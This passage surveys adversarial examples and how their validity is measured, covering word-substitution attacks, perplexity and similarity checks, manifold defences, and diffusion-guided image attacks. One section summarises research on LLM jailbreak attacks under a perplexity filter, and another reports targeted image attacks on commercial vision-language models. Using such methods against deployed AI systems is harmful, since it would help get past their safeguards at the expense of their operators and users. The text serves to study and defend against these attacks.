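Anyone who compares an altered text with the original can see the edit, and changing one letter can reverse the meaning, as when "the dog is now asleep" becomes "the dog is not asleep". Limiting the size of an edit is therefore much less effective for text than for images at keeping the change unnoticeable and the meaning intact. Researchers need other ways to check that an altered text reads naturally and still means the same, and most researchers use automatic measures.

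### Points between the words

A language model converts each token into a vector, and an attacker who can see the model's internals can adjust that vector gradually. But GPT-2, for example, has only 50,257 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, so almost none of the possible vectors match a token. To get a text that someone could type, the attacker has to replace the adjusted vector with a real token's vector, usually the nearest one.

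Suppose word vectors have two coordinates, *a* and *b*, and a film-review classifier scores a word as *a* − 3*b*, with positive scores meaning praise. The word "good" is at (1, 0) and scores 1. An attack moves it by about 0.35 to (0.89, 0.33), where the score is −0.1. If "good" is still the nearest word, rounding to the nearest word undoes the attack. If "bad" is at (0.8, 0.5), it is nearer, so rounding puts "bad" in the review. The score becomes −0.7, which is correct because the review is now negative.

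Rounding an embedding to the nearest word can replace a word with its opposite. Opposites occur in similar sentences, so embeddings learned from text often place them close together. Some attacks therefore choose replacements with "counter-fitted" embeddings, which, as Morris and colleagues explain, move synonyms closer together and antonyms further apart.

Defenders can train a model directly on vectors that match no word. *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Nguyen and Luu, 2022) describes several methods for doing this. An early one allowed any vector within a fixed distance of the original. A later one allows only weighted averages of the vectors for a word's synonyms, with a penalty that pushes the average towards a single real word. An average of "good" and "decent" isn't a word, but it is closer to something an attacker could write than an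 arbitrary nearby vector.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of *n* tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it.

If the model gives the four words in "a dog runs fast" probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.1, their product is 0.0001 and the perplexity is 0.0001^(−1/4), or 10. The perplexity would be the same if each word were picked at random from ten equally likely words. If an attack changes "fast" to "fasts", which the model gives a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity rises to 100. But if the attack changes "fast" to "slowly", and the two are equally likely, the meaning is reversed while the perplexity stays at 10.

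Perplexity is also an unreliable guide to fluency. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 texts from well-regarded Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and longer texts usually scored lower. For example, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity" scored 188. The sentence before it scored 77, and the two together scored 61. A filter with a limit of 100 would reject the quoted sentence alone but accept the pair. This is a problem for captions, which are usually short.

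Repeating the last ten tokens of every text 12 times, by contrast, lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 4.8 and did not raise it for any text. A perplexity filter would therefore accept an answer that ends "computer science science science". Deleting the final punctuation mark, which readers hardly notice, raised the average from 169 to 280. (A few texts with very high perplexities inflate these averages.) *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) measured perplexity with a newer language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also found that repetitive, incoherent answers could have low perplexity.

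### Prompts under a common limit

Attacks on chat models use prompts that range from gibberish to ordinary prose, so their success rates are hard to compare unless every prompt has to meet the same standard. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, set such a standard with a very simple language model, which estimates the probability of a token from the previous token alone:

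$$P(w_n \mid w_{n-1}) = \frac{C(w_{n-1}, w_n)}{C(w_{n-1})}$$

Here *C* counts how often a token or a pair of tokens occurs in a collection of about a trillion tokens. Adding 1 to each pair's count keeps unseen pairs from getting a probability of zero. A prompt passes if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276, a limit chosen so that 99.9% of natural text would pass.

A limit based on counts of neighbouring token pairs is the same whichever chat model is under attack, and anyone can look up which pair made a prompt fail. The counts also don't rely on a neural network, which an attacker might be able to fool. But they cover only neighbouring tokens, so a meaningless phrase such as "in the end of the first time to be" can pass because each pair in it is common.

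Boreiko and colleagues adapted five attacks to this limit and tested them on ten small open models. The strongest attack succeeded 89% of the time without the limit and 82% with it, and the next strongest fell from 28% to 24%. Both search for effective strings token by token, and the limit blocked most of the strings their original versions produced. The success rates of the three attacks designed to produce fluent text fell by at most three percentage points, but these attacks succeeded only 10% to 19% of the time under the limit.

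The attacker therefore lost little by keeping the text likely by this standard. But the standard is lenient. A stretch of text fails only if its pairs have a typical probability below about 1 in 38,000, so much of what passes may still look odd to a reader. Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) found in *Breaking the Assumptions* that attacks written in fluent language pass perplexity filters.

### Similarity of meaning

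To check whether an edit preserves the meaning, many attacks use a sentence encoder, a network that turns a text into one vector. They accept the edit if the cosine similarity between the vectors of the original and altered texts is above a threshold.

*Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) shows how this check can make an encoder's mistake look like the classifier's. In one example, a classifier correctly decides that "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". An attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the classifier correctly says that the sentences now contradict each other. But the encoder gives the two versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93, well above the usual thresholds, so the attack counts as a success. Morris calls such cases second-order adversarial examples.

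To test how easily an attacker can fool the encoders, Morris replaced at least three words with antonyms and looked for cases where the similarity stayed high. At any given similarity threshold, ordinary synonym attacks on classifiers succeeded more than twice as often as the antonym attacks on the encoders. Morris infers that most reported adversarial examples may be genuine. This inference is reasonable, but the antonym attack had to change at least three words, so its success rate is weak evidence of how often a single replacement reverses the meaning.

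The right threshold also depends on the length of the text. Suppose an encoder simply adds up one vector per word, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. If we replace one of *n* words with a word whose similarity to the original is ρ, the similarity of the two texts is

$$\frac{n-1+\rho}{n}$$

Let ρ be 0.9 for a synonym and 0.6 for an antonym. In a five-word text, replacing one word with a synonym gives a score of 0.98 and replacing it with an antonym gives 0.92, so a threshold of 0.98 separates them. In a 20-word text, the antonym also scores 0.98 and passes. In a three-word question, even the synonym scores only 0.97, so the check would reject a change from "Is it large?" to "Is it big?".

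Morris notes that replacing one word affects an encoder's output less as the text grows, so some attacks compare only a window of about 15 words around each edit. Published similarity thresholds also vary widely. Earlier attacks used 0.5 or 0.8, while Morris and colleagues arrived at 0.98 by matching the threshold to people's judgements.

### Grammar and spelling

Morris and colleagues ran a rule-based grammar checker, LanguageTool, on 3,115 texts before and after two word-replacement attacks. Wrong verb forms after "can't" or "did", as in "can't compares", rose from 25 to 328, and plurals after "a", as in "a grates", rose from 20 to 294. People rarely make these mistakes, which makes them good signs of tampering.

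But a grammar checker can accept a replacement that changes the meaning, such as "the dog is not asleep" for "the dog is now asleep". It may also reject natural writing that breaks a rule of standard English, such as "me and him went home". Morris and colleagues note that their checker worked poorly on some film reviews because the dataset stores them in lower case, with punctuation separated from the words.

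Grammar checks restrict attackers much less than meaning checks do. Morris and colleagues built an attack with strict limits on grammar, word similarity and sentence similarity, and it fooled a film-review classifier 10.6% of the time. Dropping the grammar check raised this to 11.6%, dropping the sentence-similarity limit raised it to 28.7%, and dropping the word-similarity limit raised it to 52.9%.

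Edit distance is the fewest character insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into another. It works well for typos, which readers can usually correct. But it doesn't measure changes in meaning. Changing "a man on a boat" to "a man on a goat" takes one edit, while changing "sofa" to "couch" takes four, even though the meaning stays the same.

Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, faced this problem when they trained CLIP's text encoder to ignore one-character changes. They cite an earlier finding that such a change can turn the name of one object into that of another, and image generators then draw the new object. They therefore forbid edits that create a new English word. This rule blocks "goat", but it would also block a harmless change from "grey" to "gray".

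Training CLIP without the rule lowered its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs from 74.7% to 65.5%. Training with the rule lowered accuracy only slightly and still made the text encoder much more robust to typos. Accuracy probably fell further without the rule because the encoder learned to treat "boat" and "goat" as the same thing, which makes it harder to match a photograph to the right label. Invalid adversarial examples can therefore damage a model that trains on them, as well as distort a test.

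### Texts that drift from natural ones

None of these measures gives a distance to a manifold of natural text. Nguyen and Luu tried to measure such a distance using contextual embeddings, which depend on all the words in a text. They ran each text through a language model and represented it as a single vector.

Previous studies had found that such vectors form separate clusters, so Nguyen and Luu assume that the manifold is a union of disconnected pieces:

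$$\mathcal{T} = \bigcup_i \mathcal{T}_i$$

An ordinary generator's random input *z* varies continuously over a connected space, so the generator's outputs are connected too, and some fall in the gaps between clusters. To produce disconnected pieces, Nguyen and Luu trained a generator *G* with a second input, *c*, that selects a piece. Training also adjusts how often *G* uses each piece.

Their defence replaces a text's vector *t* with a similar one that the generator can produce. A network first estimates which piece *t* belongs to. The defence then draws several random values of *z*, runs the generator on each, and keeps the output closest to *t*:

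$$\hat t = G(z^*, c_t), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z}\, \|G(z, c_t) - t\|_2$$

The classifier receives *t̂* instead of *t*. The distance between *t* and *t̂* is an estimate of how far the text is from the manifold.

To test whether adversarial texts leave the manifold, researchers compared film reviews with two altered versions, one with replacement words chosen by an attack and one with the same share of words replaced by random synonyms. The adversarial reviews were clearly farther from the estimated manifold than the originals, but the randomly altered ones were almost the same distance from it as the originals. Replacing words therefore doesn't by itself move a text off the estimated manifold. Many image studies lack a comparison with random changes.

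However, this doesn't show that the adversarial reviews read unnaturally. The attack searches for words that change the classifier's answer and can stop as soon as it finds them. If positive and negative reviews form separate clusters, the altered review may end up in the gap between them because it is ambiguous to the model, even if a reader would find it normal.

The table gives accuracy under BERT-Attack, which uses a language model to suggest replacement words that fit the context. The attack could replace up to 30% of the words in news texts and 10% in reviews. BERT and RoBERTa are the language models that produced the vectors.

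| Language model | Texts | No defence | Best of three earlier defences | Manifold projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | News | 39.0% | 52.3% | 55.2% |
| BERT | Film reviews | 1.0% | 30.7% | 33.7% |
| BERT | Yelp reviews | 2.8% | 43.8% | 28.6% |
| RoBERTa | News | 44.5% | 54.5% | 56.7% |
| RoBERTa | Film reviews | 0.1% | 40.6% | 51.6% |
| RoBERTa | Yelp reviews | 9.0% | 48.3% | 51.0% |

Projection helped in every case and changed accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.1 percentage points. With 1,000 texts per test, its leads of two or three points over the earlier defences could be due to chance. Against an attack that takes synonyms from a thesaurus, the lead was sometimes much larger. With BERT on news texts, for example, accuracy was 70.0% with projection and 39.3% with the best earlier defence.

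The defence depended on the generator's output being in separate pieces. When Nguyen and Luu used a generator with connected output, accuracy on attacked film reviews fell from 33.7% to 4.3% with BERT and from 51.6% to 2.9% with RoBERTa. Seeking a closer match to the original vector, by drawing too many values of *z* or refining *z* by gradient descent, slightly reduced accuracy. They suggest that a very close match may come from an improbable input to the generator and so may not lie on the true manifold. Much of the protection may instead come from the network that selects the piece, which acts rather like a second classifier. The attacks were standard ones, not designed to defeat projection, and similar defences for images lost much of their apparent strength under adaptive attacks.

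### Do token embeddings form a manifold?

*Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) seems to contradict the assumption behind this defence. The paper covers the vectors a language model assigns to single tokens before using any context.

Like the dimension estimates for images, the test measures how fast the number of neighbours grows with the distance *r* from a given token. On a smooth manifold, a graph of the logarithm of this number against the logarithm of *r* is a straight line whose slope is the manifold's dimension. If the slope changes significantly within a limited range of distances, the test rejects the hypothesis that the space around that token is a smooth, gently curved manifold. A more lenient test rejects it only if the slope rises as *r* grows. This test allows the slope to fall, as it would on a garden hose, which is a surface up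 close but resembles a line from farther away.

| Model | Tokens | Rejections, manifold test | Rejections, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 |

Only about one token in a thousand fails the manifold test, but a single definite failure rules out a manifold of the assumed kind for the whole vocabulary. The other tokens may be irregular too, because passing the test doesn't prove regularity. The estimated local dimension also varies greatly. It is 2 or less at a quarter of Pythia's tokens and at least 235 at another quarter. The main weakness is that Robinson and colleagues chose the test's range of distances by inspecting graphs for a sample of tokens. A manifold that bends more sharply than they assumed could also fail the test.

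Many of the irregular tokens are fragments of words or can only begin a word. Some have several meanings or grammatical roles that a single vector has to represent, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb.

The two studies don't directly conflict. Nguyen and Luu tested different language models and assumed separate pieces rather than a single smooth manifold. They used one vector for each whole text, taken after the model had processed the context. Context can separate the uses of a word, so the vectors for "she bought a new monitor" and "nurses monitor the patient" can be far apart even though both contain the same token.

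Robinson and colleagues argue that context doesn't reliably remove the irregularities. They prove that if the set of single tokens isn't a manifold, the set of token sequences can't be a manifold at two consecutive lengths. They also give conditions under which the irregularities usually persist in a model's output. For Mistral, with a full context of 4,096 tokens, this result requires at least 97 output tokens. Nguyen and Luu's defence uses only one vector per text, so the theorem doesn't show whether that vector has the same irregularities.

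Nguyen and Luu measured distance to what a generator can produce. They did not prove that natural texts form a manifold, but the measure can be useful even if natural texts have a more complicated structure. The irregular tokens matter more for attacks that adjust token vectors and then round them to real tokens. Robinson and colleagues suggest that even small changes could make this rounding unstable.

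### When one word makes a caption false

Joint image-text attacks usually change one word of the caption, which sounds like a strict limit. But the way they choose the word favours false captions. *Set-level Guidance Attack* looks for the altered caption that matches the photograph least:

$$t' = \arg\min_{t' \in B(t)} \cos\big(E_T(t'),\, E_I(x)\big)$$

where *x* is the photograph, *E*_T and *E*_I are the text and image encoders, and *B*(*t*) contains the permitted changes to the caption *t*. If the encoders work well, a false caption matches the photograph less than a true one does. Suppose the caption is "a brown dog runs on the beach". Replacing "dog" with "horse" will probably lower the similarity more than replacing it with "hound". If the model then retrieves a photograph of a horse, it has answered correctly, but the attack counts this as a success.

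Recent attacks keep this design. In *A Two-Stage Globally-Diverse Adversarial Attack for Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) replace one word and also choose the caption that matches the image least. They add thesaurus synonyms to the candidates a language model suggests, and say that replacing only the most disruptive word limits the change in meaning. But in a short caption, that word may well name the main object.

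In *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) replace one word of the text, considering ten candidates, and state that the altered text should keep its original meaning to a human reader. But their objective lowers the caption's similarity to its own photograph and raises its similarity to unrelated ones, so a caption that accurately describes another photograph would satisfy this objective well.

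The published success rates don't measure how many altered captions are false. Abad Rocamora and colleagues cite a study of another text attack in which 56.5% of the changes altered the meaning. One-word changes succeeded against CLIP 25.89% of the time. If 56.5% of those successes also altered the meaning, only about 11% of attempts would be valid successes. The true share for captions could be higher or lower.

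Questions about images can be even shorter. They averaged 6.2 words in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog* (Yu and Rieser, 2022), which attacked systems that hold a conversation about a picture. In "Is it sunny?", the only word left to change after excluding common function words is "sunny", and replacing it with "cloudy" would change the correct answer. Yu and Rieser therefore require that people still give the altered question its original answer, as well as setting limits on similarity and grammar. They also note that many of the words such attacks substitute as synonyms aren't synonyms.

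A changed answer may also be as good as the original one. The systems rank 100 possible answers, and an attack counts as successful if a different answer comes first, even if the change is only from "yes" to "yeah". For one system, the attack reduced the share of questions with the correct answer ranked first by 18.0% relative to its original level. A ranking score that gives credit for similar answers fell by only 10.7%.

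A measure that uses only the text cannot determine whether a change to a caption is valid. Changing "dog" to "terrier", for example, keeps the caption true only if the photograph shows a terrier. An image-text model can compare the new caption with the photograph, but the new word was chosen to mislead this kind of model. The most dependable check is to show people the photograph with the altered caption and ask whether the caption is still true.

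## Methods that keep perturbations realistic

Most automatic checks judge an altered input after the attack has produced it. An attacker can also restrict the search itself, so that every candidate is, say, a recoloured photograph or the output of an image generator. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\theta}\; L\big(f(T_\theta(x)),\, y\big)$$

where *T* is a family of natural changes and θ holds its settings, such as the strength of a colour shift. The attacker adjusts θ rather than separate pixels. The realism of the result depends on how well the family matches real variation, and even a fully natural change can alter the correct label.

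### Colour, texture and scenery

An image can stay realistic when its colours change, because the same scene has different colours at noon and at dusk. ColorFool recolours the parts of an image according to what they depict, and Natural Color Fool searches a library of realistic colour distributions for one that makes the classifier err. The changes can be large. *ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) reports a PSNR of 15.0 decibels for Natural Color Fool, which corresponds to a typical change of 45/255 per pixel value. For comparison, noise at 8/255 gives about 30 decibels.

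A colour shift can leave a photograph looking natural but make its label wrong. ImageNet has separate classes for red, grey and Arctic foxes, so turning a red fox white may produce an ordinary picture of an Arctic fox, which a classifier would be right to label "Arctic fox".

Other attacks limit texture. Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, use a wavelet transform *W*, which splits an image into patterns of different sizes, from fine grain to broad shading. They build the perturbation from the photograph's own patterns and also cap the change to each pixel:

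$$\delta = \sum_k \alpha_k\, W^{-1}\big(M_k \odot W(x)\big)$$

The mask *M*ₖ keeps only patterns of size *k*, and αₖ is a learned weight. Strengthening the grain of a brick wall this way adds almost nothing to a clear sky, where noise would be easy to see. But the perturbation depends on the photograph. Fang and colleagues want one perturbation that works on every photograph, and grain from a brick wall would look out of place in another picture's sky.

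Image editors that follow written instructions allow much broader changes. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search over such instructions with a method called Adversarial Scenario Attack (ASA). In each round, a language model looks at the photograph and proposes one edit to the background, one to the weather or lighting, and one to the object's material or colour. The editor FLUX.2 carries out each edit, and the attacker submits the new image *x′* to the classifier and computes

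$$J = \max_{c \neq y} F_c(x') - F_y(x')$$

where *F*_c is the classifier's confidence in class *c*. If it gives "red fox" 0.7 and its next choice 0.2, the score is −0.5. A positive score means that the classifier has made an error. The language model then refines the best edit and avoids features of the other two. The attack also joins edits, such as fog and a beach, and keeps a combination only if it raises the score. After an error, the language model compares the new image with the original and rejects it if the main object has changed or the edit looks implausible.

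With at most 100 submissions per image, ASA succeeded on 94.10% of images against ResNet-50 and on 77.90% against MambaVision, the lowest rate among eight classifiers. It fooled two adversarially trained classifiers even more often, on 95.87% and 97.69% of images, so training against small pixel changes gave no visible protection against a new background or bad weather. Successful attacks needed 6 to 14 submissions on average. The best rival method reached 82.62% on ResNet-50 with about half as many submissions, but most of the rivals have to keep each pixel close to its original value, which is harder.

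Song and colleagues then applied each edit, unchanged, to 50 new photographs of the same class. Classifiers mislabelled between 31% and 58% of the edited photographs, depending on the classifier and on which model the search had attacked. These figures seem to include photographs that the classifier already mislabelled before the edit. Classifiers like these mislabel roughly 15% to 25% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, so the edits account for only some of the errors.

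Editing the background can also make a second label correct. If an instruction names another ImageNet category, such as a lakeside, Song and colleagues accept that category as an answer and count the attack as a failure. This happened in 0.9% to 6.5% of the instructions. But the editor can still add an object that the instruction doesn't mention, and a classifier that names this object isn't clearly wrong.

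The table compares ASA with colour attacks and with two attacks that alter images through a diffusion model, DiffAttack and ACA. All the attacks targeted the Swin classifier. ASA and ColorFool needed only its outputs, while the other three used its gradients. The average covers eleven classifiers, including Swin.

| Attack | Success on Swin | Average success | Similarity to original | Fréchet distance |
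|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorFool | 60.6% | 30.7% | 0.95 | 48.55 |
| Natural Color Fool | 83.6% | 36.3% | 0.96 | 41.47 |
| DiffAttack | 89.8% | 58.5% | 0.75 | 52.66 |
| ACA | 80.8% | 62.2% | 0.53 | 66.18 |
| ASA | 89.3% | 55.9% | 0.78 | 60.64 |

The attacks that transferred best also changed the images most. DINOv2, which produced the similarity scores, is trained to give recoloured copies of an image similar features, so the scores are probably too high for the colour attacks. Scores that don't use the original image rank the attacks differently. On NIMA, which predicts how people would rate a photograph's appearance, ACA had the highest score (5.38) and Natural Color Fool one of the lowest (4.90). ACA's images may therefore look good but no longer show the original scene.

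### Steering a diffusion model

A class name or caption can tell a diffusion model what to draw as it removes noise step by step. To turn this process into an attack, Huang and Tang add a small push from the classifier after every step:

$$\tilde{x}_{t-1} = \bar{x}_{t-1} + \sigma_t^2\, s\, \nabla \log p_f(y_{\text{target}} \mid \bar{x}_{t-1})$$

Here *x̄*ₜ₋₁ is the image after an ordinary denoising step towards the true class, σₜ is the size of the random noise in that step, *p_f* is the probability the classifier gives to the attacker's target class (a wrong class), and *s* is the guidance strength. The formula follows from Bayes' theorem. The log-density of images that the classifier assigns to the target class is, up to a constant, the log-density of natural images plus the log-probability of that class. The diffusion model provides the gradient of the first term, and the classifier provides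 that of the second.

Huang and Tang's full method also blends in a real photograph. At each step, a map of the areas that most influence the classifier determines how much of a noisy copy of the photograph to paste into the image. After 1,000 steps, the attack adds noise to the finished picture, pushes it towards the target class and starts again, for three rounds in total.

With full access to ResNet-50, the method succeeded 97.6% of the time, and the same images fooled nine other classifiers 51.20% of the time on average. Its Fréchet distance was 44.93, the best of the attacks Huang and Tang compared. Much of this quality may come from the pasted photograph. When they chose the areas with a different kind of map, the distance rose to 56.76, worse than the 48.64 they report for DiffAttack.

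These generator-based attacks take the true label to be the class name given to the generator. If a generator is prompted for a fox but guided towards the classifier's "wolf" label, it may produce an actual wolf. The attack would then be counted as a success even though the classifier labelled the image correctly.

A generator's manifold also reflects its training data and its errors. Stable Diffusion, for example, learned from web images that include paintings and advertisements, so a painted fox can lie on its manifold but would be unusual among ImageNet photographs. If a generator often draws hands with six fingers, an attack that stays on its manifold can produce them too.

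### Changing the starting point or every step

DiffAttack and ACA begin with a given photograph and look for a latent code that reproduces it. They run the denoising backwards to find a slightly noisy version of the photograph's code, from which ordinary denoising would return to nearly the same picture. The attack then searches for a nearby code *z* that fools a classifier:

$$\max_{z}\; L\big(f(G(z)),\, y\big)$$

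where *G* stands for the remaining denoising steps and the decoder. DiffAttack also disturbs the attention that links the caption to parts of the image, while trying to preserve the picture's structure. Unlike a search through a decoder alone, these attacks pass the altered code through the denoiser, which can remove some unnatural changes.

Both methods design the image on one classifier and rely on it to fool others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, query the attacked classifier itself and need only its output probabilities. They find the noisy code in the same way, then alternate between denoising the code and changing it. To choose a change, they estimate the gradient from random trial directions *u*ₖ:

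$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{k=1}^{q} \frac{S(z+\eta u_k) - S(z)}{\eta}\, u_k$$

where *S* is the log-probability of the strongest wrong class and η is a small step. If a trial direction raises *S*, it counts in favour of moving that way. Every coordinate of the code then moves by a fixed amount in the direction that the estimate suggests, by at most 0.1 in total per round. The attack acts during the last 5 of 20 denoising steps and once before them. With 60 queries each time, it uses at most 360 per image.

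The table shows the average accuracy of eleven classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. APA-GC is another diffusion attack that transfers from one classifier to others, and S²I-FGSM adds ordinary pixel noise.

| Attack | Queries per image | Accuracy under attack | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| S²I-FGSM | 0 | 41.9% | 77.2 |
| Natural Color Fool | 0 | 58.4% | 67.6 |
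| DiffAttack | 0 | 39.4% | 65.4 |
| ACA | 0 | 38.6% | 64.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Chen and colleagues, basic attack | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, basic attack | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| With rival-class guidance, strength 2.5 | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 |
| With rival-class guidance, strength 1.5 | 725 | 7.9% | 63.0 |
| With rival-class guidance, strength 2.5 | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |
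| With prompt search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |

Unaltered photographs have a distance of 57.8 from the reference set, so the basic attack adds less than 2. It is also stronger than most transfer attacks, but it queries the target classifier hundreds of times, which transfer attacks don't do at all. On four adversarially trained classifiers, the basic attack reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 15.5% with 360 queries, while ACA reduced it to 35.4%.

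Chen and colleagues note that, in individual pictures, ACA redraws parts of the scene and once added an extra aircraft, while APA-GC leaves scribble-like marks. Their own attack mainly changed fine textures, such as a licence plate. But its average SSIM was only about 0.68 on ResNet-50, so the pictures changed more than the small rise in Fréchet distance suggests. Encoding and rebuilding the photographs may have caused part of that change.

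Chen and colleagues also tested a version that changes only the starting code, not the denoising steps. With the same limit and number of queries, it reduced ResNet-50's accuracy to 34.5%, compared with 21.8% when the attack changed the code at every step. The Fréchet distance was slightly lower, at 58.6 against 59.7. A larger limit on the starting code reduced accuracy to 20.9% at a distance of 58.9. So when the two versions reduced accuracy by similar amounts, their images were similarly realistic by this measure. The main advantage of changing every step was speed, at about 10 seconds per image instead of 47.

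Staying very close to the original can make an attack fragile. Latent-HSJA, which uses only the classifier's predicted label, starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while keeping the wrong label. As queries rose from 360 to 7,200, the Fréchet distance fell from 67.5 to 60.9. But ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 37.9% to 45.2%, because many images ended up so close to the decision boundary that rounding the pixels to whole brightness levels restored the correct label.

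### Why strong guidance leaves the manifold

A diffusion model pulls a noisy image towards natural data, while the attack pushes it towards a wrong answer. Consider a single direction perpendicular to the manifold. At noise level σ, the density of noisy natural images falls with the distance *v* from the manifold as exp(−*v*²/2σ²). If the classifier's gradient in this direction is *g*, guidance of strength *s* multiplies the density by exp(*sgv*), and the product is highest at

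$$v = s\,g\,\sigma^2$$

With σ = 0.1 and *g* = 5, a strength of 1 shifts the most likely position by 0.05, half the typical size of the noise. A strength of 10 shifts it by 0.5, five times that size. The denoising network was almost never trained on inputs so far out, so its estimate of the way back may be wrong.

The formula also implies that the shift disappears as the noise shrinks to zero. A perfect denoiser taking tiny steps would therefore return the image to the manifold, consistent with the theorem that the score points towards it. Real attacks, however, use an approximate denoiser and a limited number of steps. In Chen and colleagues' attack, the limit on each change also stays at 0.1 when hardly any noise is left, and only the decoder runs after the last change. In each round, the attack stops changing the code once the classifier is wrong, which probably keeps many of these last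 changes small.

An ordinary classifier's gradient also points mostly normal to the manifold, so the denoiser removes much of each guidance push. An attacker who raises *s* to compensate pushes the image further off the manifold before the denoiser acts.

Even with a perfect diffusion model, strong guidance can change the label. Suppose a generator prompted for a fox produces a wolf once in 1,000 attempts. The classifier gives "wolf" a probability of 0.99 for these wolves and 0.01 for the foxes. Guidance of strength *s* weights each picture by this probability raised to the power *s*. At strength 1, wolves make up 9% of the guided samples. At strength 2 they make up 91%, because squaring 0.01 cuts the weight of each fox picture by a factor of 100. All the pictures remain natural, but most of the apparent successes are wolves that the classifier labels correctly.

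Chen and colleagues provide the clearest measurements of guidance strength. Their rival-class guidance comes from the diffusion model itself. At each step, one query finds the classifier's strongest wrong class, and the predicted noise becomes

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + w(\epsilon_y - \epsilon_\varnothing) + s(\epsilon_r - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

where the three predictions are for no class, the original class *y* and the rival class *r*. The original class always has weight *w* = 2.5. Across six ways of searching, a strength of 1.5 raised the Fréchet distance by 2.1 to 4.5, and a strength of 2.5 raised it by 5.4 to 9.3. At 2.5, the rival class has as much weight as the original, so the model has to draw something highly typical of both. Few photographs are, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that features of the rival class can appear.

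Guidance mainly reduces the number of queries needed. With rival-class guidance at strength 2.5, 365 queries reduced accuracy about as much as 720 queries did without guidance, but the Fréchet distance was 67.5 instead of 59.6. Without the search for a better code, rival-class guidance at strength 1.5 left ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy.

Their alternative, prompt search, looks for a small change to the embedding of the original class name that makes the classifier fail. It never names another class. Across the six search methods, it reduced accuracy by 5.9 to 24.6 percentage points and raised the Fréchet distance by at most 0.7.

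### Guided attacks on image-text models

An image-text model has no fixed list of classes, so the guidance needs a different target. In *Efficient Generation of Targeted and Transferable Adversarial Examples for Vision-Language Models*, Guo, Pang and colleagues (2024) choose an unrelated caption, have Stable Diffusion draw it, and use the drawing *x*_target. Their method, AdvDiffVLM, adds moderate noise to the original photograph and then denoises it in the direction

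$$\nabla\log p(x_t) + s\sum_i w_i\,\nabla\cos\big(\phi_i(x_t),\,\phi_i(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

where φ₁ to φ₄ are four CLIP image encoders. The weights *w*ᵢ keep any one encoder from dominating, and a cap on the gradient limits each push. The attack repeats the whole process ten times.

Guo and colleagues count an attack as successful when the attacked model's description includes the main object of the target caption. The table compares their method with SIA-CWA, which adds noise of up to 16/255 designed using the same encoders. They tested each commercial model on 100 images, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

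| Attacked model | SIA-CWA | AdvDiffVLM |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 51.8% | 66.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 47.8% | 58.6% |
| LLaVA | 89.5% | 91.2% |
| GPT-4V | 35% | 37% |
| Gemini | 12% | 17% |
| Copilot | 25% | 26% |
| ERNIE Bot | 50% | 58% |

With 100 images, the differences on commercial models could be due to chance. AdvDiffVLM's images were somewhat closer to natural ones, with a Fréchet distance of 107.4 compared with 125.3 for SIA-CWA.

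Guidance tended to concentrate visible features of the target in one part of the picture. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues repeatedly replace random patches with noisy patches of the original, mostly in the areas that matter for recognising it. With a single round of the attack, this reduced the Fréchet distance from 111.9 to 96.1 but slightly lowered the attack's success. After ten rounds, the distance was 107.4, and BRISQUE, a score that rises with visible distortion, had increased from 16.8 to 33.0, although they say that further rounds improve visual quality.

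Visible target features also raise doubts about validity. If the altered photograph contains a faint skateboarder, a model that mentions a skateboarder isn't simply wrong. The quality scores don't resolve these doubts, because they don't measure what people see in the picture.

Purification partly tests whether such images lie on a diffusion model's manifold, because a purifier should largely preserve changes that are natural and large enough to survive its added noise. With DiffPure in front of the model, AdvDiffVLM's success rate fell from 66.7% to 10.2% on BLIP-2 and from 91.2% to 18.0% on LLaVA. The success rate of SIA-CWA, which adds pixel noise, fell further, to 2.6% and 4.0%. The guided changes therefore survived better than pixel noise, but the purifier removed most of their effect. Huang and Tang report a smaller drop for their attack on a classifier, 18.7 percentage points from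 93.4%. Neither their attack nor AdvDiffVLM took the purifier into account.

### Scores from different papers

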